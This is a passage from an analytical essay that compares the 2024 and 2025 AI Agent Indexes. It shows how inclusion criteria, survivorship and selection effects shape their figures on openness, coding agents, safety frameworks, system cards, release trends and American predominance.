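The remaining gap, from 35% to 23%, amounts to about three products: if ten of the 30 had been open instead of seven, the share would have been 33%. The two editions also measured slightly different things. The 2025 figure counts products with an open-source agent framework or harness (another word for scaffold), while the 2024 figure counts systems with available code. Excluding coding-only tools could have raised or lowered the share, because the rejected candidates include open-source tools such as Aider and Cline as well as closed ones such as Cursor. The two Indexes are therefore weak evidence that companies became more secretive.

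### Coding agents and advice to policymakers

The finding about what agents are for is the most sensitive to the inclusion criteria. Three quarters of the systems in the 2024 Index specialized in software engineering or computer use, so Casper and colleagues concluded that policy researchers and practitioners should prioritize these domains.

Software engineering agents probably predominated partly because the compilers' sources included the leaderboard for SWE-bench, a test in which systems fix real software problems. The compilers also used the leaderboard for GAIA, a test for general assistants.

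A year later, enterprise platforms were the largest group. Staufer and colleagues report that the most commonly advertised uses were research and information synthesis (12 products) and automating business functions such as sales and support (11). A policymaker who read only this edition would probably focus first on office work.

The general-purpose rule alone could have produced much of this difference. Judging by their names and main uses, about 20 of the 95 candidates for the 2025 Index were coding tools. Only three of those, or their close equivalents, made the final list (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI), where they were 10% of the 30 entries. Without the rule, if the other 17 had met every remaining condition, coding tools would have made up 20 of 47 entries, or 43%. Some would surely have failed another condition, and a fair comparison would also add specialist tools for law or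 customer service. Even so, one condition can change coding from a minor category to the largest use.

Neither catalogue is a good guide for policymakers deciding which domain deserves attention first. That depends on how much people use agents in each domain and what happens when the agents fail. The number of products is a poor substitute for this information, since one popular coding agent may matter more than twenty obscure ones.

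### Response rates

The response rate among developers fell from 36% to 23% in the second year. Staufer and colleagues attribute the drop to the narrower criteria, because the earlier Index included academic groups, which had a high response rate.

They don't publish separate response rates for companies and universities, but a rough calculation shows that their explanation could be enough. A 36% response rate across 67 systems means about 24 responses. If companies had responded at the 2025 rate of 23%, they would have supplied about 11 of these, from 49 systems. The other 13 would have had to come from the 18 academic systems, a rate of 72%, which is high but believable for researchers whose work someone wants to describe.

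The timing of the requests may also have mattered. For the 2024 Index, the compilers contacted each developer after finishing the relevant draft. In the second year they wrote to every company on 12 December and asked for corrections by 11 January, a period that includes Christmas and New Year. A company that would have replied at another time of year might have missed the email.

It isn't clear what the 23% is a percentage of, either. Seven of 30 products and five of 22 developers both round to 23%.

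### Safety frameworks and the route through commitments

The share of systems with a safety policy or framework rose from 19% to 50%, the largest apparent improvement in the table. The inclusion of academic systems in the 2024 Index explains little of this rise. Even if all 13 policies in that Index belonged to companies, the share among company systems would have been only 27%.

The impact conditions suggest another explanation, though this is an inference the compilers don't test. A product can meet these conditions if its developer has signed one of two sets of safety commitments. Signatories of the international set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promised to publish a safety framework. The Index therefore uses one sign of attention to safety to choose products, then counts a closely related sign among those products.

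A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 100 developers, of whom 20 have signed the commitments and published a framework. Eight of the other 80 also have a framework, so the true share is 28%. A catalogue includes all 20 signatories and, for unrelated reasons, 20 of the others, two of whom have a framework. In the catalogue, 22 of the 40 developers, or 55%, have a framework.

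The effect in the real Index is probably much smaller, because the routes overlap. A company that has signed the commitments is often worth more than $1 billion, so its products would qualify anyway. The signature can change the result only for some smaller companies. Staufer and colleagues print the relevant values only for Claude Code and don't report how many entries depend on one route alone. Their published dataset covers the inclusion fields, so a reader could measure the effect by removing the commitments from the rule, seeing which entries drop out and recalculating the share.

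Company size probably matters more than the commitments. A developer worth billions usually has lawyers, policy staff and large customers who ask for documents. A market-value criterion therefore also selects for companies that publish frameworks, even though it doesn't mention safety.

The 50% figure also depends on what one counts. The paper reports that 15 products reference a framework and ten have no framework documentation, which leaves five in neither group. The country breakdown in Staufer and colleagues implies that about 20 products, or two thirds of the list, have some kind of framework.

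The 15 are products, though the website describes them as half of all developers. Counting developers instead could lower the share below half. The paper names the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft as examples, and those three companies have eight of the 30 entries. If all eight are among the 15, the other seven come from at most seven more developers, for a total of at most ten out of 22, or 45%.

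Safety frameworks may have become more common during 2025, but the two percentages can't show by how much, because the second edition covered larger developers, used a broader question and included several entries for some companies.

### Agent-specific system cards

A system card documents how a developer tested a model or product and what risks it found. Staufer and colleagues name four agents with their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The share of agents with their own card ranges from 3% to 31%, depending on how one counts.

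| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| The four agents, out of all 30 entries | 13% |
| The four agents, out of the 13 with "frontier levels of autonomy" | 31% |
| Only agents that have an entry, out of 30 | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Only agents with an entry and a dedicated card, out of 30 | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Developers with at least one card, out of 22 | 3 of 22 (14%) |

The second row comes from the AI Agent Index website, which reports that developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself for only 4 of the 13 most autonomous agents. Restricting the count to these agents raises the share with a card from 13% to 31%. Yet the higher figure may alarm readers more, since safety tests seem most necessary for these agents. If all four agents with cards are among the 13, none of the other 17 entries has a card, and a catalogue that required more autonomy would have reported a much higher disclosure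 rate for the same industry.

The third row leaves out Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which has no entry of its own. The fourth row reflects an inconsistency in the final version of Staufer and colleagues' paper, published at the FAccT conference in June 2026. The findings list four agents with their own system cards, but in the case study of ChatGPT Agent, that system is one of only two with a "dedicated" card, along with Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

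Claude Code's entry may explain the discrepancy. Under safety evaluations, it cites a section on agentic misuse in the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. A reader could count that section as an evaluation of the agent or require a separate document about Claude Code. Either reading is defensible, but a cataloguer should apply the same one to every product.

All five results support the conclusion that few developers publish safety tests of their agents, but they wouldn't be much use for measuring progress. If the next edition reported 20%, that figure could be a large improvement on 3% or a decline from 31%.

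### Whether releases are accelerating

Staufer and colleagues think two trends are apparent despite the differences between the editions: poor transparency about safety and an increasing rate of new qualifying systems. The second claim is much less secure, because both catalogues list what was available on a particular date.

The 2024 Index covers systems deployed from early 2023 onwards, and about half of them date from the last six months of 2024. But Casper and colleagues left out systems that were obsolete by the end of the year. An agent released in spring 2023 had more than 18 months to become obsolete, while one released in November 2024 had only a few weeks. The list would therefore contain more recent releases than old ones even if developers had released agents at a constant rate.

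The size of this effect depends on how quickly agents become obsolete. Suppose developers released the same number of agents in each of the four half-years, and a fixed share of the surviving agents became obsolete every six months.

| Share becoming obsolete every six months | Share of the final list released in the last six months |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| 30% | 39% |
| 50% | 53% |

At the highest rate, with half of all systems lost every six months, about half of the final list would be recent even without any acceleration. That rate seems too fast for commercial products, although it may be realistic for research code that nobody maintains. Some of the increase was probably real, but it is impossible to tell how much from a list of only the surviving systems.

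In the 2025 Index, 24 of the 30 products were released or received major agentic updates in 2024 and 2025. The first product on the list, ChatGPT, came out in November 2022, so those two years make up 24 of the 38 months covered, or 63%. Evenly spaced releases would have put about 19 products in that period. The actual count is only five higher, and it includes older products that received updates, as any product a company still maintains is likely to have done.

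The search also favoured recent products. In one chatbot prompt, the compilers asked which major new agents had "come to the market in 2024 and 2025". A list built partly from the answers would contain many products from those years whatever the true trend was. The prompt was reasonable for finding current agents, but it makes the list poor evidence about trends in release dates.

More products pass a fixed test of ability as the underlying models improve, so even a perfect record of qualifying systems couldn't measure the pace of launches. To measure that, a cataloguer would need to list every launch, including products that companies later withdrew, without applying any test of ability.

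### Sparse safety disclosure

The other trend holds up well, since the large majority of systems disclosed nothing about internal safety evaluations under either inclusion rule. In 2024, five systems had public information about these evaluations. In 2025, five of the 30 products disclosed internal safety results. The share rose from 7% to 17% only because the second list was shorter.

The finding that most products do not disclose internal results would very likely hold even if the compilers had admitted all 95 candidates. For a majority to disclose them, 43 of the 65 rejected products, or 66%, would have to do so. Only 17% of the accepted products do, even though they come disproportionately from large companies, which both teams found to be the most open about safety. A rate about four times as high among the rejected products would be very surprising.

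The share of missing information also stays high when the mix of products changes. In the 2025 Index, 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%) have no public information. The share is highest for enterprise platforms, at 66%, and the 2024 rules had no separate provision for this kind of builder. Excluding enterprise platforms lowers the overall share to 66 of 136 fields (49%).

One of the eight safety fields records known incidents, and the compilers found none for 22 products. These entries arguably shouldn't count as missing information, because the products may have had no incidents rather than unreported ones. Without this field, information is missing from 113 of 210 entries, or 54%, so excluding it changes the share little.

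Of the 30 products in the 2025 data, the paper names three with documented third-party testing and reports no information for 23, which leaves four unexplained. The share with external testing is therefore between 10% and 23%, compared with 9% a year earlier. It is low in either case, and a change of a few products could come from how strictly an annotator read the documents.

The finding that holds under both sets of inclusion criteria is about disclosure. Neither team could see tests that a company had run but not published. A low figure is therefore good evidence that outsiders can't check how developers test their agents, but much weaker evidence that developers don't test them. It supports requiring publication more strongly than requiring more tests.

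### American predominance

American developers account for about two thirds of the entries in both lists, but counting each developer once removes the small rise from 67% to 70%. The 2025 Index has 22 developers, 13 of them (59%) American. The American share of entries is higher because OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity have 12 entries between them.

The 2024 Index had fewer repeated names. Google DeepMind had three entries, and OpenAI, Stanford, Berkeley and the National University of Singapore had two each, so 61 developers produced the 67 systems. Between 40 and 42 of them (66% to 69%) were American, depending on whether the compilers placed Google DeepMind in the United States or Britain. Counted by developer, the American share fell by at least six points instead of rising by three. Neither change means much with lists this short, but the majority is American by every count.

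American developers also account for a majority of all 95 candidates, counting the 65 that were rejected. This majority requires at least 27 of the rejected products to be American, and well over 27 are, including three from Amazon and others from Oracle, Databricks, Palantir and Workday.

However, the two editions share some biases, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it may seem. Five of the nine people who compiled the second Index had also worked on the first. The 2024 Index included only systems described in English, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that it has relatively few from non-Western developers. The second team added Mandarin sources but still relied partly on Google searches and may have missed documents in other languages.

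A team in Beijing that started from Chinese app stores and company registers might well produce a list with a Chinese majority. The two Indexes are good evidence that American companies make most of the agents prominent in English-language sources, but they can't show who makes most of the world's agents. A third edition under similar rules couldn't show this either.
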